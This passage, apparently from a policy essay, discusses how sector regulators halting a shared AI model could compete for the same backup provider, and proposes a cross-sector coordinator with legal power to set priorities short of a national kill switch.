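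The regulators' responses can also conflict. If all three did stop the model, they might each tell their organisations to switch to the same competitor, which had enough spare capacity for only one sector. The banks might get it because they signed first, while the ambulance service waited. Each regulator would have done what it could for its own sector within its powers, but none could order the competitor to serve the ambulance service first.

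A coordinator could fill this gap without the power to stop any model. It would compare reports from different sectors, maintain the list of services that share a model, and decide who gets scarce staff and computing first. These powers would be much smaller than a national kill switch and harder to use against a particular developer. Before an emergency, the coordinator would still need to be given legal authority to set those priorities, since a bank that has paid for backup capacity is unlikely to give it up because an adviser asks.
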